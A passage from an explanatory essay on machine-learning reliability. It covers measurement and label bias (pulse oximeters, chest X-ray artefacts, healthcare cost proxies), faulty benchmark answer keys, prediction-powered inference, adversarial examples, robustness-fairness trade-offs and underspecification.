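| Reading above 94% despite a true value of 92% or less, range over five devices | 1.2–26.9% | 7.6–62.2% |

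Suppose a patient's true saturation is 91% and a device's random errors follow a bell curve with a spread (standard deviation) of 2 points. An unbiased device reads above 94% about 7% of the time, and a bias of +1 point raises this to 16%. Manufacturers usually report the root mean square error, which combines bias and random error as √(bias² + spread²). With the added bias, this figure rises only from 2.0 to 2.2. Martin and colleagues found the same insensitivity in their data. The international standard for oximeters relies on this one figure, requires only ten test subjects and sets no requirement for skin tone.

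All five devices read too high at low saturations and too low at high ones. An upward shift in readings on dark skin therefore made them more accurate for well-oxygenated patients with dark skin, who also had fewer false alarms. The results may not apply to hospital-grade oximeters or to healthier people at home, since poor circulation in critically ill patients can increase the effect of skin colour. It is also uncertain how much harm the errors do. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a systematic review, reports that hidden low oxygen is likely to be more common in Black patients, but it found too few comparable studies for firm conclusions about the clinical effects.

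The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned the public in February 2021 that skin pigmentation can affect the readings, but it did not propose new tests until January 2025, after two expert panels, in the draft guidance *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025). According to Martin and colleagues, the draft recommends at least 150 participants with a wide range of skin tones and allows bias to differ by up to 1.5 points across a range of skin tones slightly wider than the one they compared. The largest difference they measured was about 1.5 points, so a device with the error rates in the table could pass.

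The FDA's oximeter guidance won't bind manufacturers even when it is final. Guidance from 2013 already recommended testing on diverse skin tones, but only 25% of the FDA's clearance summaries since 2016 mentioned race, ethnicity or skin colour, according to an analysis reported by the trade magazine Sleep Review. Finishing the new guidance is only a second-tier priority for the agency's 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

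### Traces of the hospital in X-rays

A chest X-ray image also contains traces of how it was made. Scanners differ in contrast and sharpness, technicians place metal letters on the image to mark left and right, and hospitals crop and compress their files in different ways. A model will use these traces, which a person ignores, if they help to predict the label.

In 2018, John Zech and colleagues tested models that detect pneumonia in X-rays. Their images came mainly from two sources. About 34% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York had a pneumonia label, compared with about 1% of those from a US National Institutes of Health collection. A network could identify an image's source more than 99.9% of the time. Ranking the images by source alone put a random pneumonia case above a random healthy one 86% of the time, counting ties as half. The trained pneumonia model did so 93% of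 the time on this mixture, but only 82% of the time on images from a third hospital system.

Early COVID-19 models had a more extreme version of the same problem, because developers often took all their positive X-rays from one collection and all their negative ones from another. Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee found in 2021 that such models did almost perfectly on held-out images from the same collections and far worse on images from elsewhere. They traced which pixels mattered and found that the models relied partly on text markers and the edges of the image.

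This happens only when two faults occur together. The traces are systematic errors in the input, and the way developers gathered the images made those errors correlate with the disease. If both hospitals had the same share of pneumonia cases, knowing the hospital would not help a model predict pneumonia. Developers can therefore either remove the traces or balance the sources, and balancing is often more feasible because nobody can list every trace.

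### Proxy labels

Sometimes a label accurately measures the wrong quantity. Jacobs and Wallach use the social science term "construct" for something that people cannot observe directly, such as teaching quality or the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Somebody has to choose an observable quantity to represent it. In their view, many of the harms that people attribute to unfair algorithms arise from mismatches between a construct and the quantity chosen to represent it.

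The best-documented case of biased labels concerns American programs that give extra care to patients with complex illnesses. To choose the patients, hospitals and insurers used commercial models that predict next year's health costs. Cost is easy to record and rises with illness, but it is lower for equally sick people who have poor access to care.

Ziad Obermeyer and three colleagues examined one such model in 2019, using a large teaching hospital's records on about 6,000 Black and 43,500 White patients. The model did not use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. The researchers therefore compared its scores with the patients' health, which it had not learned from. Among patients at the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had on average 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. The researchers estimated that removing this gap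 would have raised the Black share of the selected patients from 18% to 47%. Black patients had generated about $1,800 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of illnesses.

They then changed only the label, keeping the same inputs and method. Black patients made up 14% of the top 3% when a new model was trained to predict total cost, and 27% when one was trained to predict the number of chronic illnesses. The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on national data and found a similar bias. A label that combined cost with health reduced it by 84%.

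The number of recorded illnesses is also an imperfect measure of health, because a doctor has to diagnose an illness before it enters the record. If Black patients see doctors less often, the comparison probably understates how sick they are. The researchers partly addressed this by using laboratory values such as blood sugar and cholesterol, which showed the same pattern.

Criminal justice has no such second measure. For COMPAS, a commercial model that some US courts use, reoffending means a new arrest within two years. Arrest records leave out crimes the police never solve and include people who did nothing. Coston and colleagues point out that a model that looks accurate at predicting arrests may be quite inaccurate at predicting crime, particularly since arrest rates differ between races even for offences they commit at about the same rate.

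Coston and colleagues consider reliability, in the psychologists' sense of consistency, necessary but not sufficient for validity. A model that predicts arrests with perfect consistency may still be an invalid predictor of crime. They suggest that designers first ask what they would want to know from an oracle. For a child-protection hotline, the question might be whether a child will suffer harm in the next year, but the available record is whether somebody calls about the child again. People call more often about poor families and families of colour than about other families at the same level of risk. Writing down the question beside the available record makes this gap hard to overlook.

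### Faulty answer keys

Errors in test labels distort the score and leave the model itself untouched. The simplest case is a yes-or-no test with 10% of its answers flipped at random. A model that is right 95% of the time then scores

0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86%,

and one that is right 90% of the time scores 82%. Both scores are too low, and the gap between the models shrinks from five points to four. Errors that follow a pattern can instead raise a score, as with the doctors who called doubtful moles malignant.

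Rabanser and colleagues excluded 24 of tau-bench's 50 airline tasks from their main results because they were faulty. They also compared agents' results on all 50 tasks with their results on the other 26. On those 26, accuracy was significantly higher for all agents, and predictability and safety were better for almost all of them.

The largest gain was in how well the agents' stated confidence matched their success rates. In the worst case, where all 24 answer keys reject the right result, an agent that is right 90% of the time scores only 0.9 × 26 ÷ 50 = 47%. If it reports 90% confidence, it appears overconfident by 43 percentage points, entirely because of errors in the keys.

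Consistency did not reliably improve on the sound tasks, possibly because its formula counts repeated failure as consistent. If an agent solves a task correctly five times but the answer key is wrong, it is marked as failing all five times and scores as perfectly consistent. Repeated runs therefore can't reveal an error in the key that is the same every time.

OpenAI found comparable faults in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from real software projects that developers had used for more than a year to compare their models. A model submits a change to the code, and automated tests check whether it works. In an audit published in February 2026, OpenAI examined 138 tasks that models often failed. In at least 59.4% of them (about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole set), the tests rejected correct solutions. The 59.4% rate can't be assumed for the other 362 tasks, because OpenAI chose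 the tasks most likely to have faults.

The audit also found that some of the problems were in leading models' training data. If a test accepts only the original programmers' solution, down to a name that the task never mentions, a model that memorized that solution passes while a model that writes a different correct solution fails. Because this error affects some models more than others, it can change their ranking as well as lower their scores.

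### Finding the bias

Repeated readings from one instrument, like the cook's four weighings, cannot reveal its bias b, because b cancels when one reading is subtracted from another. Repetition can still expose an inconsistent instrument. Jacobs and Wallach mention a respected New York teacher who scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next on a statistical model of teaching quality. Two scores of 6 would have looked much more credible, but they could have been just as wrong.

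Agreement between people has the same limit, because a bias that two doctors share cancels out when somebody compares their labels.

If the reference measurement is unbiased, subtracting it from the reading leaves b plus random error. Averaging this difference over enough pairs of measurements gives an estimate of b. With a typical random error of 3 points, estimating a bias to within half a point at 95% confidence takes about 140 independent pairs. Estimating the difference in bias between two groups to the same precision takes about 280 pairs in each group. Twenty readings from one patient don't count as twenty independent pairs, because the peculiarities of that patient's finger affect them all. Ten people, the minimum in the oximeter standard, are therefore far too few to detect an effect of skin colour as large as the one Martin and colleagues found.

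Testers also have to check bias at the values that matter, not just on average. An oximeter that reads too high at low saturations and too low at high ones can have an average bias near zero and still be dangerous at 91%. The cleanest check for group-dependent bias compares groups at the same reference value, because groups with the same reading may differ for other reasons.

Reference measurements are often expensive, so people use cheaper ones. Clinicians don't draw arterial blood from every patient at home, for example. But a tester doesn't need a reference measurement for every case.

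### Correcting an estimate with a few good labels

Suppose that a company wants to know what share of 10,000 customer messages are complaints. A language model marks 30% of them as complaints. People also label 500 further messages, drawn at random from the same source. On these 500, the model says 31% and the people say 25%. The model therefore overstates the share by 6 points, and the corrected estimate is

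30% + (25% − 31%) = 24%.

In 2023, Anastasios Angelopoulos and four colleagues turned this idea into a general method called prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form, the estimate is the model's average output on the large set plus the average of label minus output on the small set. The method also works for other quantities, such as the slope of a line, and gives a margin of error that holds however bad the model is.

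For a share, that margin comes from two sources. The model's share on 10,000 messages is uncertain by a little under 1 point, and the size of the correction is uncertain because it rests on 500 messages. Suppose that the model and the people disagree on 50 of the 500, with 40 extra complaints from the model and 10 from the people. The 95% margin is then about 2.9 points:

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
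|---|---|---|
| Model alone, 10,000 messages | 30% | ±0.9 points |
| People alone, 500 messages | 25% | ±3.8 points |
| Both combined | 24% | ±2.9 points |

The uncorrected estimate has by far the smallest margin of error, but it is the only one of the three whose error would remain with more data. The combined estimate is better than one from the 500 hand labels alone because the model is right often enough to be informative about the other 10,000 messages. If the model and the hand labels disagreed on 100 messages instead of 50, with the same net difference of 6 points, the combined estimate's margin would be about 4.0 points, and the company would do better to use the hand labels alone. A later version of the method avoids this problem by giving a poor model less weight.

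The correction changes only the total, so it does not help a customer whose message the model misread. It also requires the 500 messages to come from the same source as the rest. If people label only messages that look interesting, or only last year's, the 6-point correction may not apply. A single correction for everybody can also hide opposite errors in two groups, so a company that wants a figure for each language its customers write in needs hand labels in each language.

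### When no reference exists

Prediction-powered inference replaces the model's bias with the bias of the people who label the data. If they overlook some complaints, such as sarcastic ones, 24% is an estimate of the share they would label as complaints and may be lower than the real share.

Crime, intelligence and poverty have no measurement that everyone accepts as true. One way to check a measurement is to compare it with another that is likely to fail for different reasons. Surveys of victims miss crimes that people forget or won't talk about, but they don't depend on whom the police arrest. If surveys and arrest records agree, a shared error is less likely. Agreement between two models that both learned from arrests provides no such evidence, and Jacobs and Wallach warn that it creates a false sense of security.

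The other option is to state how large the bias could plausibly be and calculate the range of possible true values. If the people in the example never mark an ordinary message as a complaint but miss up to a fifth of the real complaints, the true share lies between 24% and 24 ÷ 0.8 = 30%, before allowing for the margin of error. Only knowledge from outside the data can justify the figure of one fifth, because the messages and labels look the same whether it is right or wrong.

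## How stability and measurement bias bear on each other

A model can be stable under small input changes without being free of measurement bias, and vice versa, so testers have to check both. The two still interact in practice, because a faulty sensor changes the model's input and training for stability can reinforce a faulty label.

### Four thermometers

Four thermometers measure a bath of water at exactly 50 °C. Between readings, somebody moves each probe a few millimetres, which doesn't change the water's temperature. A stable thermometer gives the same reading after each move. An unstable one reads 2 °C above or below its average, equally often. A biased one reads 2 °C too high on average.

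| Thermometer | Typical readings (°C) | Mean squared error, one reading | Mean squared error, average of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable, unbiased | 50, 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Unstable, unbiased | 48, 52 | 4 | 0.04 |
| Stable, biased | 52, 52 | 4 | 4 |
| Unstable, biased | 50, 54 | 8 | 4.04 |

The mean squared error is the average squared gap between the result and the true value. For an average of n independent readings, it is

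bias² + spread² ÷ n,

where the spread is the typical size of the random error. A tester who knows only that a thermometer has an error of 4 can't tell whether to take more readings or recalibrate it. The average approaches the true value only if the bias is zero, a condition that Jacobs and Wallach also attach to measuring a person's height with a ruler.

Instability and measurement bias are independent in any model that returns a number. Adding 2 to every output shifts the bias by 2 but leaves the difference between any two outputs unchanged, so no stability test can detect the shift. Conversely, adding 2 to half of the outputs and subtracting 2 from the other half, in a fine checkerboard pattern over the inputs, leaves the average error unchanged but makes the model unstable almost everywhere.

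Averaging over many measurements doesn't help someone when a decision about them depends on only one. Jacobs and Wallach describe how the British benefits system Universal Credit measured monthly income over periods that started from the date of a claim. If an employer paid £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April, both payments could fall into one period, and the system would record an income of £2,000. If the period had started a day later, the system would have recorded £1,000. Over a year, the recorded income would average out to roughly the right amount, but the system set benefits month by month, so a claimant could run short after a month with two payments. Jacobs and Wallach point out that the developers might have found the fault by checking whether the start date affected the result.

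### A sensor offset as a perturbation

If a sensor adds an offset b to the true input x, the model receives x + b. The offset is a perturbation of the input, so the output stays the same if the stability radius at x is larger than the size of b.

A clinic knows the recorded input, x + b, but not the true input, x. If the stability radius at the recorded input is larger than the size of the offset b, the true input lies within that radius and the model would return the same output for it. The clinic therefore needs only an upper limit on the size of the offset. Somebody has to establish that limit by checking the instrument against a reference, but not for every patient.

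Suppose a small colour image with 3,072 values has a certificate for changes of Euclidean size up to 0.42. A camera that darkens every value by one brightness level out of 256 makes a change of size 0.22, which the certificate covers. Darkening every value by two levels makes a change of size 0.43, slightly more than the certificate covers.

Stability protects clear cases from measurement bias better than borderline ones. For example, a rule might tell patients to seek help when an oximeter shows 94% or less. If the oximeter reads 1.5 points too high, a patient whose true saturation is 91%, 3 points below the threshold, still gets a reading of 92.5% and seeks help. A patient whose true saturation is 93% gets a reading of 94.5% and wrongly stays at home.

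Making the model less sensitive would not solve this, because a model that receives only the reading cannot distinguish an offset from a real change. If an offset of 2 points never affects its output, a real fall of 2 points can't either. A model with another input, such as a reading from a different type of sensor, may be able to distinguish them.

An output can also stay the same under an offset larger than its stability radius. The radius is set by the most harmful direction of change, and an offset, which no attacker chose, may point in a different direction. In the linear model with 10,000 features, the worst change of 0.03 per feature lowers the score by 3. If half of the weights are positive and half are negative, an offset of +0.03 in every feature leaves the score unchanged. A tester who suspects a particular offset can add it to the test inputs and count how many outputs change.

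A guarantee about small changes often does not cover real changes of equipment or surroundings, because they are too large. Freiesleben and Grote mention a model that, during development, diagnosed a diabetic eye disease as well as certified specialists did. In a field study in Thailand, it could not grade many of the photographs because of poor lighting. Freiesleben and Grote distinguish testing a finished model from improving it. Testing might use images from other X-ray machines, and improving might mean training a new model on images altered to resemble the expected conditions.

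### Biased labels and training for stability

Stability under small input changes does not correct a wrong label. Suppose a model's error at x is 2, and small changes to x move its output by at most 0.3 and leave the true value unchanged. The error at every neighbouring input is then between 1.7 and 2.3. If the model's output at x were correct, the error at those inputs would be at most 0.3.

Adversarial training can enlarge the region in which a model gives a wrong answer, because it keeps the original label on every altered copy of a training example, even when that label is wrong. An ordinary network that has memorized the wrong label "malignant" for a harmless mole might return it only for changes of up to 0.01 per pixel. Adversarial training with a limit of 0.03 penalises the network unless it returns "malignant" for all changes of up to 0.03.

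Random labeling errors do less harm if the training set contains near-duplicates. Suppose eleven photographs of harmless moles are so similar that their perturbation sets overlap, and a doctor mislabeled one by accident. No model can be stable on all eleven and match every label, so training will usually produce a model that fits the ten correct labels instead of the wrong one. If the doctor mislabeled all eleven because such moles look suspicious, no label in the data contradicts the error, and the model learns it. Averaging likewise reduces random error but not bias. However, few photographs in a real collection are this similar.

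Biased labels also distort measured robust accuracy. Suppose a test set of 1,000 moles contains 100 harmless ones that doctors labeled malignant, and a model returns "malignant" for all 100 even under small input changes. If its measured robust accuracy is 75%, then 100 of the 750 answers counted as correct are wrong, and the true figure is 65%. If an attack changed one of those 100 outputs to "benign", it would count as successful even though it corrected the diagnosis.

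Training for stability can also make a wrong decision harder to reverse. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) defines a counterfactual as the closest input that gets a different output, so its distance from the original input is the stability radius. If biased labels lead a bank's model to reject a good applicant, a larger radius means her application would have to change more before the model accepted her.

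### Buckner's argument about artefacts

In 2020 the philosopher Cameron Buckner proposed that some adversarial examples may come from something like a measurement fault inside the network. His argument has roughly these steps:

1. Attacks on image classifiers alter patterns that the networks use and people cannot make sense of.
2. Some of these patterns are predictive. A network trained only on adversarial images with seemingly wrong labels went on to classify ordinary photographs well, so the patterns are more than noise.
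3. A predictive pattern need not belong to the object in the picture. It may be an artefact, which is a systematic, reproducible pattern that arises when an instrument interacts with the world, such as lens flare.
4. Networks transform their inputs through many layers, and this processing could create artefacts too.
5. An artefact can mislead people who don't know how it arises, but once they know, they can remove it or use it as evidence.

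Buckner concludes that researchers should neither discard these patterns nor use them naively, and that they need a theory of the artefacts neural networks produce.

He had a precedent for the claim that networks create artefacts. Early image generators often produced pictures with a faint checkerboard pattern. Researchers traced the pattern to the way the networks enlarged images, and could then reduce it.

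The Gibbs phenomenon shows how an artefact can be both useful and misleading. Engineers often approximate a signal by adding up smooth waves. Next to a sudden jump, the sum overshoots by about 9% of the jump's height. Adding more waves squeezes the overshoot closer to the jump but never removes it. The overshoot marks where the jump is, which may help someone time heartbeats, but using the same curve to read the heart's voltage and calibrate a pacemaker could lead to a serious mistake.

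Like measurement bias, an artefact is systematic, and averaging does not remove it. But this kind would arise in the network's processing, after the camera has recorded the images and the doctors have labelled them. If Buckner is right, stability tests could expose a systematic fault that no check of the sensors or labels would find.

Ilyas and colleagues hold the main rival view, that the patterns are really in the data but people can't see them. Buckner takes this possibility seriously. Many animals have four types of colour receptor, and a bird's plumage can contain real contrasts that are invisible to most people. Buckner suggests analysing the same data with many methods, since a pattern that appears under all of them is less likely to be an artefact.

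By that test, the evidence somewhat favours real patterns, because attacks often carry over between networks of different designs. But these networks have much in common, including their training method, so attacks may carry over because the networks share a fault.

Eric Wallace questioned what the relabeling experiment proves. The labels came from a network that had learned from correctly labeled images, so the new network may have copied some of the first network's knowledge. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this description, but replied that the new network could have acquired that knowledge only through the patterns people can't see. Their reply supports the claim that the patterns are predictive, but doesn't settle whether they started in the data or in the first network's processing.

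Buckner himself raises a difficulty with the definition. If an artefact is an unwanted pattern, the same overshoot is an artefact for the person setting the pacemaker and a signal for the person timing heartbeats. He therefore wants researchers to classify the patterns by type and origin. Gabriel Goh had begun this work by describing "containments", which mix a sound feature with a useless, easily altered one. Buckner suggests treating these as unwanted artefacts, because a more reliable feature would predict at least as well. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) credited such comments with refining their understanding, for example by making useful non-robust features visible.

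*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* offers a possible explanation for such artefacts. Its main experiments used small networks that pack 100 features into 20 numbers. The researchers controlled how densely the networks packed the features by varying how often each feature was present. Denser packing generally made the networks easier to attack, and adversarial training made the packing less dense. In ResNet18, an ordinary image classifier, they could test only the effect of adversarial training, using an indirect measure of packing.

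On this account, the fragile patterns are a side effect of how the network stores features, but they still carry information because they combine features that are useful to it. The case for this account is incomplete, since *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* concludes that interference between features is enough to make a network fragile, but not that it is necessary.

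### Freiesleben's causal account

Freiesleben asks whether a feature causes the outcome, whereas Buckner asks how a pattern arises. In one of Freiesleben's examples, a bank's model rejects a loan application. The model would have accepted the applicant if she had earned €5,000 more a year and had one fewer loan, which helps explain the decision. She could also have tricked the model into accepting her by falsely claiming to own two more pets.

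Counterfactuals and adversarial examples both change a model's output, so a stability test alone can't separate them. Freiesleben therefore requires an adversarial example to be misclassified relative to a true label. A perfect digit classifier would still have counterfactuals, because a 3 can be altered into a 9, but it would have no adversarial examples. This definition depends on a reference measurement, usually an expert's judgement, and Freiesleben concedes that true labels are often expensive or unknown.

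Freiesleben suggests getting around this by treating adversarial examples as small changes in causally irrelevant features that unjustly influence the prediction. A bank could then reject the influence of pets without knowing whether this applicant would repay. But this requires knowing which features are causes, which is hard to find out. For images, he doubts that single pixels are even the right units for describing causes.

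The two accounts can conflict over the same feature. The number of pets on an honest loan application accurately records a real fact, so it isn't an artefact, but it has no causal bearing on repayment. Freiesleben and Grote later combined the accounts. They argue that coping with attacks requires separating legitimate predictive features from illegitimate ones that people can't interpret, and separating causes from mere associations. They consider both tasks extremely hard. Grote and colleagues cite Buckner and Freiesleben in support of what they call the predominant interpretation, that networks detect useful features people can't perceive. Their summary omits Buckner's doubt about whether the features are artefacts.

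### Classes that gain less from adversarial training

Training for stability can also make a model's errors more uneven across classes, even when the measurements are correct. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained one network design with and without adversarial examples on CIFAR-10, which has the same number of images in each class. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 8/255. The table gives error rates for the two classes with the most errors after ordinary training and for two with few errors.

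| Class | Unaltered images, ordinary training | Unaltered images, adversarial training | Attacked images, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |

Under attack, the ordinarily trained network misclassified every image, while the adversarially trained network correctly classified 65.7% of the cars but only 17.3% of the cats. Adversarial training also raised the error rate on unaltered images by 23.5 percentage points for cats and 4.3 for cars. However, the error rates for both classes roughly tripled, so part of the wider gap might just reflect a less accurate network.

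Xu and colleagues asked the same question and answered it with a simple case in which the training method itself favours one class. Suppose a single measurement separates moles into two equally common classes. Benign moles average −3 with a spread of 1, and malignant moles average +3 with a spread of 2, because they vary more. Both follow bell curves. For unaltered moles, the boundary with the fewest errors is at −0.78. If an attacker can shift each measurement by up to 1, the best boundary moves to −0.34, closer to the malignant moles:

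| Boundary | Benign moles misclassified | Malignant moles misclassified | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.78, no attack | 1.3% | 3.0% | 2.1% |
| −0.34, no attack | 0.4% | 4.7% | 2.6% |
| −0.78, under attack | 11.0% | 8.3% | 9.6% |
| −0.34, under attack | 4.8% | 12.1% | 8.5% |

Because the benign moles cluster tightly, the attack pushes many of them across the original boundary. Moving the boundary prevents more of these errors than it causes among the malignant moles. Average accuracy under attack improves, but the model misses more cancers with or without an attack. More data would not correct this, because the new boundary is already the best one for the training objective.

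Xu and colleagues proved that the harder class always loses ordinary accuracy in this kind of two-class problem. They observed similar gaps with another network design, another dataset and randomised smoothing. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) also found gaps across many set-ups, and adversarial training seemed to widen them. It attributes the gaps partly to classes that have similar features. Giving some classes more weight in training reduced overall accuracy or robustness.

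*GF-Score* (2026) cites earlier evidence that robust accuracy can differ by more than 30 points between classes, and lists several proposed corrections. It adds a way to measure this gap in a finished model without running attacks.

These experiments compare classes of objects, not groups of people. Xu and colleagues warn that a face recognition system trained for stability might protect some ethnic groups less than others, but their experiments don't test this.

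### Whether bias belongs in the word "reliability"

Psychologists would call the stable thermometer that reads 2 °C too high reliable but not valid, whereas under the two-part notion of reliability its bias makes it unreliable. Jacobs and Wallach apply the psychologists' terms to computer systems, comparing reliability roughly to precision and validity roughly to the absence of bias. They assess reliability by asking whether similar inputs, possibly at different times, give similar outputs, which is close to the stability condition.

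The best argument for keeping bias out of reliability is that inconsistency and bias need different tests and remedies. A tester can check a model's consistency without knowing any right answers, but needs a reference to find its bias. Validity is also much broader than freedom from bias. It includes whether a measurement captures the whole of a concept, whether it picks up a different concept by accident, and what happens when people use it. Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree and say that people have to support claims of validity with critical reasoning. Treating bias as part of reliability could make it seem that calibration is enough to establish validity.

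But the psychologists' usage can hide serious faults. One common measure of reliability is the variance of the consistent part of the readings divided by their total variance. If the true values have a variance of 4 and the random error has a variance of 1, reliability is 4 ÷ 5 = 0.80, and adding 10 to every reading leaves it unchanged. If the instrument instead reads 1.5 too high for half of the people, and the two halves have the same true values on average, the offset adds 0.56 to the variance. This counts as consistent variance because the offset recurs each time those people are measured. The bias against one group therefore raises reliability to 4.56 ÷ 5.56 = 0.82.

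The argument for defining reliability as both stability and freedom from measurement bias is that people act on the output of a model they are told is reliable. If a nurse is told that a thermometer is reliable but its readings are always off by 2 °C, she will treat the wrong patients. If the word requires both conditions, a supplier cannot call a model reliable just because it is consistent. The definition also excludes models that faithfully reproduce biased labels, which count as reliable in learning theory, where accuracy is measured against recorded labels.

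The two-part notion of reliability has two drawbacks. First, a developer told only that a model is unreliable doesn't know whether to make it more stable or look for a better reference. Second, freedom from measurement bias can be much harder to check than stability. No accepted reference exists for a person's actual criminal behaviour, so nobody could fully establish that a model predicting it is reliable in this sense. Psychologists could still measure and report the model's consistency, as long as readers did not take a high score as evidence that its predictions were right.

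## Whether the two conditions justify relying on a model

A supplier who wants a clinic to rely on a mole classifier might argue as follows:

1. The model is accurate on test data.
2. Its outputs are stable under small changes to the input.
3. The measurements behind its inputs, training labels and test labels are free of bias.
4. Therefore the clinic may rely on its outputs.

If the three premises hold, the model will usually be right about new patients from the same source as the test patients, even if a camera darkens their photographs slightly. This doesn't establish the conclusion, because the clinic's patients may come from a different source and being usually right may not be good enough.

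### Changes larger than the ones tested

Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, describes a model that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays but also flags SARS, a related disease, as COVID-19. Suppose the model flags 95% of COVID-19 patients, all SARS patients and 1% of everyone else. The table shows the results at two hospitals with 1,000 patients each.

| | COVID-19 | SARS | Neither | Flagged | Share of flagged patients with COVID-19 |
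|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARS is rare | 200 | 2 | 798 | 200 | 95% |
| SARS is common | 200 | 200 | 600 | 396 | 48% |

Both hospitals may have perfectly calibrated X-ray machines, and the model's outputs may be stable at both. Enlarging the perturbation set would not help the supplier, because a SARS patient's X-ray differs from a COVID-19 patient's in ways that should change the answer. A model that was stable over such large changes would have to give both patients the same answer.

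The supplier could instead add the premise that the patients the model will be used on come from the same source as the patients in the test. The argument then supports a claim about averages, but nobody can check the premise by running the model on old test data. Using the model can also make the premise false. As Grote and colleagues point out, epidemic forecasts influence lockdown decisions, which change the epidemic.

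### Equally accurate models that disagree

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) called a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that perform about equally well on test data from the same source as the training data.

Their simplest example was an epidemic forecast. In a standard model, each infectious person infects β others per day while nobody is immune, and stays infectious for D days on average. Early in the epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day. The first case counts therefore reveal this difference but not β or D separately, and two very different epidemics can start in the same way:

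| β | D | Early growth rate per day | Share of the population infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 days | 0.2 | 30% |
| 1.2 | 1 day | 0.2 | 1.5% |

In D'Amour and colleagues' simulation, two forecasts fitted the early data identically, but their peaks were orders of magnitude apart. The computer returned one or the other depending on the arbitrary value of D at which it started its search.

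Both forecasts in the table satisfy the supplier's premises. The case counts can be perfect, and either forecast will match other counts from the same early weeks. Raising today's count by 1% only makes the predicted epidemic arrive about an hour earlier. Yet at most one of the forecasts can be right about the peak. Epidemiologists deal with this problem by using outside knowledge, such as how long patients stay infectious.

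The researchers found the same problem in real genetic data. They built 1,000 linear models that predict the pressure inside a person's eye from genetic variants. Many variants nearly always occur together in clusters, so developers usually keep one from each cluster, and each of the 1,000 models kept a different selection. The models did about equally well on British test subjects, but their results varied far more on people the study classed as "non-British". The rank correlation between the two sets of results was only 0.135, so choosing the best model on British data did little to help find one that would work elsewhere.

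They also trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in the random numbers used in training. The copies had almost the same accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, about 75.9%, but the researchers found substantial uncertainty about how such networks would perform under changed conditions.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguished underspecification from faults that the training data reward. For example, a model for skin lesions relied on the surgical ink doctors had used to mark suspicious ones. Any well-trained copy would learn to use the ink, because it improves the score. An underspecified procedure can produce copies with different faults, so testing one copy may reveal little about the next. This applies to stability tests too. In a simplified network that the researchers analysed mathematically, a small shift of the inputs chosen to harm one model tripled its error but hardly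 affected another, equally accurate model with different random weights.

### Measurement stability

Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, examines what this ambiguity means for models that scientists use as instruments, for example to turn sensor signals into a temperature. She defines a property called measurement stability, which a quantity has if

m₁(o, c) ≈ m₂(o, c)

for any two admissible models m₁ and m₂, every observation o, and every context c in which the quantity keeps its meaning. The sign ≈ allows for a change of scale, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit.

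A model is admissible if it comes from the stated training procedure and differs from the others only in ways the usual tests do not rule out. Developers routinely create such models when they retrain on new data, update their software or move to another institution. A model that measures the temperature of a surface instead of the air is not admissible, because it has a different target.

Stability under small input changes concerns a single model, whereas measurement stability compares different models' outputs for the same observation. Žliobaitė argues that measurement stability is independent of accuracy, calibration and robustness. Admissible models can agree with each other and still be wrong.

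### Two models of the same temperature

Žliobaitė illustrates the problem with a public dataset of air-quality readings. She built two linear models to infer temperature from absolute humidity, relative humidity and gas sensor readings. Model A used the sensors for carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides, and model B used those for hydrocarbons and nitrogen dioxide. She trained both models on the first 60% of the readings, skipped the next 20% and tested them on the last 20%, when the relation between sensor readings and temperature might have changed.

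Žliobaitė concludes that the two models' outputs cannot count as measurements of temperature, because the result depends on which model someone uses. The difference between their outputs varied systematically with the true temperature, in both size and direction, although the models appeared interchangeable by other measures. Their mean squared errors were comparable in both periods, their prediction intervals contained the true temperature roughly as often as they should, and their errors grew in similar ways when she added more and more random noise to the inputs.

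The study shows how a model can have a bias that its average error does not reveal. If model A reads 1 °C higher than model B on average when the true temperature is 10 °C, at least one of them is biased at that temperature, even if every input and label is correct. In Žliobaitė's framework, such a disagreement means the measurement is not well defined, and it does not show which model is at fault. That seems too strict in this case, because the dataset includes the recorded temperature, which can be used as a reference to check both models at 10 °C.

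The two models use different sensors, so their disagreement is not surprising. Linear regression normally has exactly one solution for given data and inputs, so chance in training cannot explain the gap, though it could for the 50 copies of ResNet-50. Comparing the two models is still justified, because Žliobaitė's definition allows models to use different inputs, and she counts changes in sensor characteristics among the variations that should not affect a measurement. People also expect a thermometer based on thermal expansion to agree with one based on infrared radiation. But the study does not show how far two models with the same sensors would disagree.

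Another difficulty is that the definition sets no threshold for ≈. If it required perfect agreement, no two real instruments would pass. Žliobaitė recommends measures of disagreement suited to the task and leaves statistical guarantees to later work. She also points to the pattern in the disagreement, which random noise would not produce.

But even a slight difference in accuracy can produce a pattern in how the models disagree. A linear model fitted by least squares pulls its predictions towards the average, and the pull is stronger when the model explains less of the variation. Suppose A explains 95% of the variance in temperature in the training data and B explains 90%. When the true temperature is 10 °C above average, A's outputs will be about 9.5 °C above average and B's about 9 °C. This gap of 0.5 °C grows as the true temperature moves further from the average. Whether the gap matters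 depends on how the temperature is used. Žliobaitė shows the size of her models' disagreement only in a graph.

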